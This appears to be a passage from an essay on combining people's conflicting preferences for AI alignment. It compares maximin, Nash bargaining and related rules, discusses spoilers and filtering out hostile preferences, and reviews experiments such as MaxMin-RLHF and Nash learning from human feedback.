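Roth proved that with three or more people, no rule can be efficient, treat people equally in symmetrical problems, and ensure that nobody loses when the group gains options that don't change anyone's best possible gain. In the example, any efficient rule gives Cara 1. Suppose the group can now choose any combination of utilities between 0 and 1 that totals no more than 2. The problem is now symmetrical, so an efficient rule that treats people equally must give each person 2/3. Cara loses a third of her utility because the group has more options. Imai keeps efficiency and symmetry but requires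 protection from such losses only in a narrower set of cases.

### Oscar the Grouch and the choice of scale

Maximin needs a zero point and a unit for each person's utility, as Garrabrant notes. Subtracting 0.2 from all of Ben's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but it makes him look worse off and raises his chance of getting his way from 50% to 60%. Doubling all of Ann's utilities makes her look better off and lowers her chance to a third. Oscar the Grouch, whose utilities are always tiny, is the extreme case. Under maximin, people therefore gain by understating their utility.

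Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 stops Oscar from winning just because his numbers are small, but maximin still favours people who are hard to satisfy. Suppose Cookie Monster needs a hundred cookies to be fully satisfied, ten other people need one each, and there are 55 to share. Maximin leaves everyone half satisfied, with 50 cookies for Cookie Monster and half a cookie for each of the others. Maximising the sum of the same utilities would give the ten a whole cookie each and Cookie Monster the remaining 45.

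### Does a spoiler capture the rule?

Critics can say that a rule that helps the worst-off will serve a spoiler, who is miserable whenever other people do well. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes a similar sensitivity in both maximin and the product, since one person with zero welfare reduces either measure to zero whatever the others have. But when everyone's zero is their own worst outcome, the product gives a lone spoiler among a hundred people a welfare of 0.01, while maximin gives them 0.5.

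The example with Heaven, the monument and Hell is worse for maximin. As before, these outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −100 to each ordinary person and 0, 0.5 and 1 to the spoiler.

| Rule | If the spoiler will accept the monument | If the spoiler values only harm |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gains over the random dictator | Heaven 97%, monument 3% | Heaven 99%, Hell 1% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, from the random dictator | Heaven 49%, monument 51% | Heaven 99%, Hell 1% |
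| Equal gains over the random dictator, in the units given | Heaven 32%, monument 68% | Heaven 99%, Hell 1% |
| Maximin, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | Monument 67%, Hell 33% | Heaven 50%, Hell 50% |

The critics are right about maximin on a 0–1 scale. On that scale, the monument is worth 0.99 to ordinary people, because Hell is so much worse, but only 0.5 to the spoiler. Maximin therefore treats the spoiler as badly off and adds Hell until both sides have 0.66.

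Maximin's defenders can point out that it also protects victims, because it ignores how many people would benefit from harming them. In Cederborg's example, a majority would mildly enjoy persecuting everyone else. Adding utilities permits the persecution once there are more than ninety persecutors for every victim. If everyone starts at 0.95, leximin forbids it however many persecutors there are, because each victim would lose 0.9 and fall to 0.05. This protection fails only when the people who want to do harm are at the bottom of the scale, as spoilers are when their wishes are frustrated.

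Rawls's own version of the principle is the best answer to the charge of capture, because it defines the least advantaged as those with the least income, wealth and power, rather than those who fall furthest short of what they want. A fanatic with a comfortable life isn't one of them, however much other people's happiness hurts him, and a poor fanatic has a claim to more money but not to anyone's suffering. However, a designer who uses this version is no longer combining people's preferences as they stand, since an unmet wish to harm others no longer counts as being badly off.

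## The case for leaving hostile preferences out

Rawls's measure of advantage leaves out most of people's wishes, including any wish to harm others. A designer could instead remove only the hostile preferences and apply any of the earlier formulas to the rest. The calculations below are original unless credited.

The argument for leaving hostile preferences out is that utilities alone don't show why somebody benefits. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses an example of Sen's with a rich person and a poor one. Under one policy, the government gives some of the rich person's wealth to the poor person. Under another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same under both policies, then so are the product, sum and minimum of their utilities, and no formula that uses only utilities can rank redistribution above torture.

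The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such cases too fantastic to count against utilitarianism, because no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that when we add utilities, enough persecutors per victim will always outweigh the victim's suffering, however mild their enjoyment. Giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't solve this. In Cederborg's example of a majority who would mildly enjoy persecuting everyone else, cutting the weight of that enjoyment to a tenth raises the number of persecutors needed per victim from 90 to 900. Chang therefore wants to exclude such preferences entirely.

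### Antisocial and external preferences

Harsanyi defended adding people's utilities together, but he left some preferences out. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He then removes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are among the true ones. His reason is that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. Someone with such feelings still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". This is kinder to the spoiler than giving zero weight to everything he wants, because it ignores his wish to thwart others but still counts his wish for food as much as anyone's.

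The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for excluding a wider range of preferences. Writing about university admissions in The New York Review of Books in 1976, he compared two rejected applicants. The University of Texas rejected one in 1945 because he was black. The University of Washington rejected the other in 1970, although it would have admitted him with the same grades if he had belonged to certain minorities. Either university could have argued that its policy benefited the community as a whole, so Dworkin needed another way to distinguish the cases.

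Dworkin began from a right to equal concern, which doesn't always mean equal shares or equal chances. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes another uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine isn't showing equal concern. As Chang explains, Dworkin then separated two kinds of preference. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about who else gets them. A white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, because otherwise people's prospects would depend on how much others like them.

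Affection, like contempt, causes this problem. Suppose an orphan and a child with two devoted parents compete for one place at a school, and each person's utility is zero if they get the result they don't want. If we count all four people, maximising the product of their utilities gives the orphan a 25% chance of the place. If we count only the children, each has a 50% chance.

Harsanyi originally included people's concern for their families and friends in social utility, but by 1992, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he wanted to exclude all external preferences. Ng (1999) would exclude bare concern for other people's welfare but include the happiness we feel at seeing them happy. If we applied the same test to hostility, the misery a spoiler feels at other people's happiness would still count.

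Chang thinks Dworkin went too far in also excluding personal preferences that depend on moral views. Some environmentalists find recycling satisfying because they believe in it. If that satisfaction didn't count, a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would count people's moral views about how to live their own lives, but not their views about how others should live.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, looks for reasons to discard perverse preferences without giving up the idea that preferences should guide decisions. He calls such exclusions "input filters". Rights usually act on the output instead, by forbidding certain results regardless of what people want. Suppose the fanatics who want to punish heretics are 1% of the population, and a right forbids the maximum punishment, leaving only Heaven and the lesser punishment. Maximizing the Nash product still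 gives the lesser punishment a 1% chance, because the fanatics' preferences still count. An input filter would remove their support for both punishments.

### Two people and one book

People's preferences about each other's lives can conflict without any malice. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example that Stanford's *Aggregation* retells. Prude most wants nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

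Suppose each person should decide what he reads. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude reading it beats Lewd reading it. Each outcome therefore loses to another, and no choice respects both people's freedom and their unanimous preference.

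To see what happens when we leave out preferences about the other person's reading, we can scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and put the middle option at 0.5.

| Outcome | Prude, everything counted | Lewd, everything counted | Prude, own reading only | Lewd, own reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

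If all of Prude's and Lewd's preferences count, maximizing either the product or the sum of their gains means that Prude reads a book he doesn't want to read. If only their preferences about their own reading count, Lewd reads it instead and each gets his best result. The conflict came entirely from their preferences about each other's reading.

The filter has a drawback, because both men would still rather have Prude read the book than have Lewd read it. Sen concluded that we can't always follow unanimous preferences. Chang would let people trade their rights, so Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. An AI could do the same by filtering preferences first and then allowing any change that everyone affected accepts.

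Neither man needs to wish the other harm. Prude may think the book would corrupt Lewd, and Lewd may think it would do Prude good. Stanford's other examples of "nosy" preferences include not wanting AI systems to deceive users and not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb. Discarding these is less reckless than it sounds, because the people a bomb might kill have a personal preference for staying alive, which still counts.

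### Giving Steve a say

Cederborg's rule, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, keeps more preferences than Dworkin's does. The AI considers a preference about Steve only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same applies to everyone else whose preferences the AI combines. Friends and parents can therefore still influence how the AI treats Steve, but the fanatics can't.

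A reviewer of Cederborg's essay suggested a smaller example, with five people, some cake and a sadist who likes spanking. Suppose the other four get 1 each from sharing the cake, 0 from having none and −5 from a spanking. The sadist gets 1 if the others are spanked, 0.5 from having all the cake and 0 if they share it without him. Under a random dictator, each of the four expects

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$$

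so they would do better to hand over all the cake. The product of gains over this baseline gives the sadist all the cake with probability 0.56. Under Cederborg's rule, his wish to spank people no longer counts, so his favourite outcome is having the cake. The random dictator then gives it to him with probability 0.2, and no bargain can improve on that for everybody. His taste for spanking had nearly tripled his chance of getting the cake.

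In the example with ninety-nine ordinary people and a spoiler who would accept a monument, the rule means that the spoiler still likes the monument, but Hell is worth no more to him than Heaven. The chance of the monument depends on the disagreement point.

| Disagreement point | Everything counted | With Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 3% | 1% |
| Each person's own worst outcome | 100% | 100% |
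| Each person's worst efficient outcome | 100% | 1% |

In the middle row, the rule doesn't help, because ordinary people's gains are still measured from Hell. But Hell is no longer Pareto efficient, because nobody's counted preferences favour it. So Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's idea of looking for the worst outcome only among the efficient ones now works, though it failed when somebody sincerely wanted an atrocity.

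If a spoiler values nothing except harm, ignoring that wish makes every outcome equally good for him. His gain is then always 0, and so is the product of everyone's gains, so the product can't rank outcomes. The designer has to multiply only the gains of people who can still gain, which makes Heaven certain.

The rule removes the spoiler's veto only when his preference is about other people. Suppose the policy x, which ninety-nine people want high, measures how well they live. The rule then excludes the spoiler's objection, and x rises from 0.1 to 1. But if x is the temperature of a building they all share, and he simply dislikes heat, his preference is about himself. He can still hold x at 0.1 if 0.1 is the disagreement point.

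### Hard cases

Out of concern for their child's welfare, one parent may want a religious school and the other a secular one. Cederborg's rule counts both preferences, so the conflict remains. Dworkin's distinction would discard both, but a small child may have no settled view of schools to use instead. The parents' concern also gives their child more influence than other children have, as in the competition with the orphan.

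The phrase "concern for well-being" is also hard to apply, because an inquisitor might sincerely want to burn Steve to save his soul. Harsanyi's test is that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own preferences, corrected for mistakes. This excludes the inquisitor's preference unless a fully informed Steve would agree with him. The test is less useful for a small child, whose preferences will depend partly on which school the parents choose.

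A dispute over land can remain after any of these filters is applied. If two families each want to live on the same plot, neither preference has to be about the other family. Each family's wish for the land is personal, as is Ann's wish to see the statue in the square. If "about" covered every preference that affects somebody else, each family could have the other's claim excluded.

Leaving out hostility can still reveal a compromise. Suppose two families want the same plot, and each gets 1 from having all of it and 0 from losing it. Half the plot would be worth 0.7 to each, but they dislike each other so much that sharing is worth only 0.4. Tossing a coin for the whole plot gives each family 0.5 on average, which is better than sharing if their dislike counts but worse if it is left out. However, hostility can be hard to identify. A family might say it just wants quiet neighbours who speak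 its language, and it is hard to tell how much of that is dislike of the neighbours it has. Chang notes that Dworkin had the same difficulty with pornography, where he thought it impossible to separate personal distaste from moral condemnation.

A victim's wish for a criminal to suffer gets no weight, because it isn't concern for the criminal's well-being and the criminal is unlikely to approve of it. Harsanyi's list of antisocial feelings also includes resentment. Prison can still be justified, because other people have a personal interest in safety. A thief might approve of punishing theft in general, since he owns things too. Many people would object that wanting a murderer punished is a demand for justice. A designer could make an exception for deserved punishment, but the fanatics also believe that heretics deserve to suffer, so the AI would need its own account of who deserves what.

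Some of those affected can't approve of anything. We can ask what a person in a coma would have approved of, but it's unclear what it would mean for a pig to approve of a preference. Cederborg's rule protects only the individuals whose preferences the AI combines. If pigs aren't among them, the rule allows a sadist's wish to hurt pigs, and also a wish to create new minds and torment them, unless someone who is included cares about them. Adding animals to the group would exclude the sadist's wish, but not the preference of someone who wants cheap bacon and is indifferent to the pig, because that preference is about food. The pig's own utility would have to count against it.

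### Who draws the line?

In a footnote, Harsanyi credits the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with the more general idea that we need only respect people's legitimate interests, but points out that Nelson gave no clear criterion for identifying them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left the problem for another occasion. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views can't replace moral judgement and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. Deciding which preferences to exclude takes moral judgement too, though people can at least read the list and object to it. Choosing a disagreement point or a common scale also takes judgement, and the spoiler examples show how much harm a bad choice can do. Cederborg replies that almost any common-sense reading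 of the rule removes the fanatics' threat, even if other cases are unclear.

Critics also object that filtering isn't neutral between people's values. Dworkin called counting external preferences double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting, because it denies equal concern to people who care about how others live. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove. Dworkin argues more convincingly that we count everyone's preferences because everyone matters equally, and that a Nazi's wish for Jews' preferences to count for less contradicts this. Chang notes that this argument would also exclude the wishes of Rawls's followers, who reject utilitarianism on egalitarian grounds. A utilitarian could consistently count wishes based on theories they think are false, but would then be acting as "a political pollster" who carries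 out popular views.

Neither argument would persuade the spoiler. Cederborg accepts this, and says that someone who hates all humans would see nothing wrong with the original proposal. Filtering therefore loses one attraction of bargaining, that everyone has a reason to take part. But a sincere spoiler would only have had a reason to take part if he were given something at the others' expense.

Hostile preferences are also hard to filter out in practice, because doing so requires knowing why people want things, and the comparisons that developers collect to train language models mostly record what people choose. Once people know that hostile reasons don't count, they have an incentive to give personal reasons instead.

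### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject combined preferences as the goal. They propose that stakeholders negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, suited to its job. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should serve its user without harming others, and might refuse a direct request to hurt someone. The assistant's standard can filter out hostile preferences without anyone having to calculate how much weight to give them.

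Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons for this change. People are unlikely ever to agree on one scale for ranking all consequences. Working out everyone's preferences and planning the best response to them would take more computation than is realistic. An AI that served all humanity impartially would also conflict with the incentives of every developer able to build one, and it would concentrate enormous power. Limited standards are easier to negotiate and to follow. They can also protect a minority directly. For example, if most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, the copyright owners could still have a veto.

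This approach needs an account of what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider requiring that everybody benefit compared with a fair starting position, which brings back the problem of choosing a disagreement point. Another option, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is to use standards that nobody could reasonably reject.

If people can't agree, an AI could follow norms they would hypothetically have agreed to. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each side can also run its own system and lose only the benefits of cooperating. For example, Prude and Lewd could have separate assistants that recommend different books. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when one side's system seriously harms the other, and hope that people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

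Separate assistants don't help Ann and Ben, because there is only one square. They might still agree to a vote or a coin toss if they also want to avoid a long quarrel. A spoiler who wants the opposite of everything Ann wants would oppose any procedure Ann expected to gain from. Under Scanlon's test, we can overrule that spoiler only by judging the refusal unreasonable, which means deciding, as Harsanyi did, that some objections don't count.

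## How common direct opposition is, and how the rules compare in experiments

A spoiler who wants the opposite of everything Ann wants may be very rare. If so, a designer could worry less about vetoes and ties and more about which rule works best for ordinary disagreements. The calculations below are original unless credited.

### Do enemies share any interests?

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a mathematical reason to think that even enemies agree about something. Two people have nothing to agree on only if one's utility function is the exact reverse of the other's, which is almost never true of utility functions picked at random.

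A small shared interest does make Nash's theorem apply, but it hardly affects the dispute. Suppose Ann and Ben's disagreement point is (0.6, 0.4), and an agreement would also bring each of them a benefit g, such as a new bench in the square. If they change the statue's chance of surviving by t, the product of their gains is

$$(g + t)(g - t) = g^2 - t^2$$

which is largest at t = 0. They get the bench, for a result of (0.6 + g, 0.4 + g), and the statue's chance of surviving stays at 0.6. Cara gets her project too, however small g is, because Ann's and Ben's gains are no longer zero.

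If the bench is worth more to Ben than to Ann, he has to concede something to Ann in the dispute over the statue. With bench benefits of 0.02 for Ann and 0.10 for Ben, the statue's chance rises to 0.64 and each of them gains 0.06 overall.

A shared benefit also weakens a spoiler's veto. In the dispute between ninety-nine people and a spoiler, a benefit of g for everyone moves the policy from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.98g, just as adding a constant of g to every gain did. A spoiler who cares a great deal about food or safety therefore gives up a lot, but one with g = 0.01 holds the policy below 0.11. This also assumes that the spoiler would go without the benefit if there were no agreement. The policy depends on how much spoilers care about other things, and the mathematical argument shows only that they probably care at least a little.

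The argument is also weaker for large groups. We can picture each person's preferences as an arrow pointing towards the changes they want. Two people are directly opposed if their arrows point in exactly opposite directions. If the arrows are 170° apart, a change halfway between them helps both people, but each gets only about 9% of what an equally large change in their own direction would give them. If three people's arrows are 120° apart, any change that helps one of them hurts another, even though no two are directly opposed.

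When there are more people than ways for outcomes to differ, there can easily be no change that helps everyone. Suppose outcomes can differ in ten independent ways and each person prefers change in a random direction. By Wendel's theorem, a result in geometric probability, the probability that some change helps everyone is one half for twenty people and about 1 in 1,900 for forty. Real preferences aren't random, since nearly everybody wants to be healthy and to get accurate answers. But an AI with millions of users could easily be unable to improve on a fallback for all of them, even if none of them is a spoiler.

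### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* shows how much two hostile groups might be able to trade. In its example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Both groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will decide what happens to the ecosystems. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so if they are equally strong, each side's expected value is 50.

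They could agree instead to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species, and robots or simulations that don't suffer could replace other animals. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would value this outcome 60% as much as victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

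If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik assumes that when the welfarists get w, the ecologists can get up to

$$100 - \frac{w^2}{100}$$

The product of gains is then largest when the welfarists get about 34, a gain of 14, and the ecologists get about 88, a gain of 8. The welfarists gain more from the deal but still end up with much less, because their fallback was worse.

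These gains depend on the shape of the curve, which Tomasik chose for illustration. If the ecologists could get only 100 − w, the two sides would be directly opposed, and neither could expect to gain by bargaining instead of fighting. Tomasik notes that when values are completely exclusive and both sides are risk-neutral, there is nothing to gain from compromise.

People often fail to make such trades even when they seem possible. Tomasik cites a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should each take the same amount out of their campaign spending and give it to a cause both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that did this. Each side may overestimate how effective its own spending is, or donors may care more about showing which side they are on. Offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise,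 though they may concede one sacred value in return for another.

Some goals also make sharing unattractive. If the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the available resources produce only a quarter of the maximum value. Two factions that each wanted to build one enormous brain would both prefer tossing a coin for all the resources to splitting them equally.

### What surveys and ratings can reveal

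Most data from people who rate AI answers can't show how opposed the raters are. Suppose half of raters prefer answer A and half prefer answer B. They might all be nearly indifferent, or they might belong to two camps that each find the other's favourite intolerable. Halpern and colleagues explain that these populations produce the same data when each person makes a single comparison. A developer therefore can't tell whether a broadly acceptable compromise would score better than A or B under the Nash product or maximin.

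Asking each person twice can help distinguish indifferent people from those with strong views. If we repeated a question, indifferent people who answered at random would give the same answer half the time, while people with strong views would nearly always do so. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of preference exist and how common each is. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

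Spoilers who want other people to suffer would be harder to count. Yudkowsky's example assumed that they make up 1% of the population, which an ordinary survey could check. But under Kosoy's recursion, one spoiler in 76,000 was enough to halve everybody's chance of existing. A survey would need about 228,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of including at least one such spoiler. If one respondent in a thousand jokingly claimed to want endless torture, the survey would include about 228 jokers and three real spoilers.

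A useful survey would therefore have to ask what people would trade as well as what they want. For example, it could ask whether someone who wants heretics to suffer would accept a monument instead, or give up the punishment in exchange for a better life. To test for direct opposition, researchers would have to offer both sides a choice between a compromise and a lottery over their favourite outcomes. If both prefer the compromise, they aren't directly opposed. If people still wanted extreme punishment after learning more and refused every trade, designers would have to take Cederborg's fanatics seriously.

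### More than one answer

Opposite preferences cause trouble only when one outcome has to serve everyone. *Mission Impossible*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers groups whose moral judgements are internally consistent but conflict with each other's about the same actions in the same situations. No single policy can satisfy them all, except in degenerate cases. Under stronger disagreement, combining their views can produce a policy that fits none of them. For example, if one group wants a firm yes and another wants a firm no, both may dislike an evasive answer.

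A chatbot can often avoid this by offering several answers. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, let a model generate k answers and the user choose one. They measure how often a random user likes at least one of these as much as an answer from any rival model that gives only one. The best rate that any method can guarantee is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 50% for one answer, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

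The model has to vary its answers. Suppose 51% of users want answer A and 49% want B. A model trained to give only the majority's favourite produces A every time, so extra attempts are useless to the other 49%. If the model instead gives each answer half the time, two attempts include a user's favourite with probability 75%, and five do so with probability 97%. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitable model always exists, and that training a model to compete against k copies of itself can find one.

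This works for recipes and essays but not for the statue. It also fails when one user's answer affects other people, as bomb instructions would, or when people object to what others read, as Prude does. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised answers can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method for writing a single statement on behalf of a group. As the model extends several drafts, the method keeps those whose lowest score from any member is highest, a rule called maximin. If two members want the statement to say opposite things, this rule does not remove their conflict.

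### Choosing a compromise for other people

When people judge compromises between groups, they prefer the proposal with the largest product of gains to the one with the largest sum. *Intuitions of Compromise* asked adults in the United States to imagine that their health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal gave three equally large groups different amounts of a benefit, such as money saved on a medical visit or extra years of life.

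In one scenario, a proposal saves two groups $101 each and the third group $1. Another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 versus 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201).

The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed, each in four versions with different kinds of benefit. Participants saw the numbers with a bar chart whose area matched the sum, a box whose volume matched the product, both, or neither. Each of these presentations had 102 participants and produced 216 answers, three for each version of each scenario.

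| Presentation | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| No chart | 116 | 37 | 63 |

The charts don't seem to explain the preference for the product, because participants chose its proposal most often when they saw the chart designed for the sum. The result without a chart is less reliable. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

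In the example above, maximin also recommends $51 for everybody, so that scenario can't show whether people prefer it or the product. In scenarios where the two differed, participants again preferred the product. They also preferred it to the sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size except those where the two rules always agreed. Earlier experiments that the researchers review found that people would rather maximise the total than help only the worst-off. The product may therefore be popular because it avoids both extremes.

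The researchers didn't build any scenario around directly opposed groups, but such groups could still arise by chance in the scenarios they generated. For example, if three proposals save one group $1, $51 and $101 and save another $101, $51 and $1, the two groups are directly opposed, assuming their utility is the money saved. However, every proposal gave every group at least a small benefit, and nobody wanted another group to suffer. Asking for the best "compromise" may also have steered people away from letting one side win.

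Unusually, the disagreement point also gave no group a veto. The researchers describe it as 1, the smallest possible benefit, but they multiply the benefits without subtracting 1. Their formula therefore measures gains from 0, and every proposal gives every group more than that.

A better test for opposed groups would describe the same dispute with different fallbacks. Participants could choose between a victory for the majority, a proportional lottery and a fair coin toss, and the experiment could ask some of them what should happen and others what would be a good compromise. If participants still supported the Nash product when it gave a spoiler a veto, that would be much stronger evidence for it. If they abandoned it, they probably like compromise rather than the formula itself.

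In real data, the sum and product rules usually lead to the same choice. The researchers compared them on three existing datasets about people's values and judgements.

| Dataset | Cases in which the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 1,521 of 98,694 (1.5%) |
| NLPositionality | 3 of 291 (1.0%) |
| Moral Machines | 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) |

They treat these figures as rough because the rates depend heavily on how one turns the data into utilities. When they picked benefits at random between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed 17% of the time.

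Language models are a poor guide to which rule people would prefer. A 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the proposal favoured by the product rule even more often than people did. But in several versions of the test, when both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that proposal no more often than chance. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that when language models distribute resources across a society, they mostly maximise the total instead, which often causes severe inequality, and that social persuasion easily changes their choices.

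### Agents with different ideas of fairness

When AI agents bargain for different people, disagreement about which rule to use can itself make the outcome worse. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple agents separately and then made them play together. One game was a repeated version of their choice between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). An agent trained to maximise the sum of payoffs aims for the first, and one that dislikes inequality aims for the second. Each would do better under the other's rule than if they failed to coordinate.

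Agents that had trained separately but shared a rule did slightly worse than agents that had trained together. Agents with different rules did much worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separate training reduced performance only slightly.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules and let it switch rules when the other agent seemed to be following a different one. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because they would follow any rule in their set that a stubborn opponent insisted on.

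In the experiments that specified a rule, the agents used the sum and an inequality-averse rule, so the results don't show how well the Nash product works. The results also depend on a surplus that both agents can lose. Ann and Ben have no such surplus when their fallback is a real outcome.

### Training models for conflicting groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) was an early attempt to train a language model with maximin. It sorts users into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward for each group, and repeatedly trains the model to raise the lowest reward. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews. Maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short, which was possible because the two preferences don't conflict.

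A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 in place of human raters. The figures below show how often each of two groups preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Preference dataset | Maximin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
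| P3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

In the last column, the second group is the minority, and single-reward training made the model worse for that group. The middle column is probably the fairer comparison, because the users in the original data were evenly divided. Maximin's advantage there is about 1 to 8 percentage points, but much of that could be noise because the evaluation used only fifty prompts.

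These groups weren't directly opposed. If they had been, one group would have preferred the new answer exactly when the other preferred the old one, and their percentages would have added up to 100. Under maximin they add up to between 110 and 118, so the groups must have shared some preferences, such as for better-written answers.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* includes a case of direct opposition. Half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half at 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons, the three answers look equally good, so training could settle on A or C by accident. If the developer records which group made each comparison and learns two separate rewards, the product and maximin both choose B, while the sum still ranks all three equally. B is no better on average than a coin toss between A and C, but the method can't randomize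 because it chooses a single answer for each prompt.

The work gives mathematical guarantees for learning such policies from limited data and doesn't test which rule people prefer. Its guarantees also depend on a constant that the designer adds to every reward to keep it positive. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so rating data can't show what the constant should be. For example, rewards of (0.5, 0.5) have a larger product than (0.9, 0.2), but adding 1 to every reward makes the second pair's product larger.

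More recent work has used the product for other purposes. *GTAlign* (2025) trains an assistant to maximise the square root of the product of two welfare scores, one for the user and one for the model. The designers want the result to be zero whenever either score is zero, and to rise whenever one score rises and the other doesn't fall. These requirements conflict, because if the user's score is zero, the product stays at zero however much the model's score rises, which is also why Cara's project failed.

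*Who Should We Listen to More* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies welfare rules to the collection of human ratings. Developers can afford these ratings for only some comparisons and use an AI's guesses for the rest. The method measures a person's welfare by how accurately the training data represents their preferences. Its main tests compare maximising average accuracy with giving priority to a chosen group and to people whom the data represents badly. With the second rule, human ratings for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on everyone's true preferences. This doesn't show how to settle a dispute, because a developer can know Ann's and Ben's preferences equally well and still have to decide about the statue.

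### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback is based on the Nash equilibrium, not Nash bargaining. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Here the players are two versions of the AI's policy. Each gives an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a random person prefers that answer to the other one. The goal of training is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

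The method needs no disagreement point because it doesn't use anyone's gains. Its results are very different from those of bargaining when there are two opposed blocs of people who always choose the answer they prefer. The figures show the chance that the larger bloc gets its way, with each person's worst outcome as the disagreement point for bargaining.

| Split | Nash bargaining | Nash learning | Sum, utilities from 0 to 1 | Maximin |
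|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 51 / 49 | 51% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | Any | Any | 50% |

Nash learning randomises mainly when majority preferences form a cycle. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, all by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare it mathematically with ordinary RLHF by how far average utility can fall below the best possible in the worst case. They assume that users' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people are more likely to choose the answer with higher utility for them when the difference between the two answers is larger. β measures how reliable these choices are.

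Some loss is unavoidable because people's choices don't fully show how strongly they feel. A user who strongly prefers A to B and one who moderately prefers it may both choose A nearly every time. If β is 5, a user chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues' formula implies that, at this β, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility.

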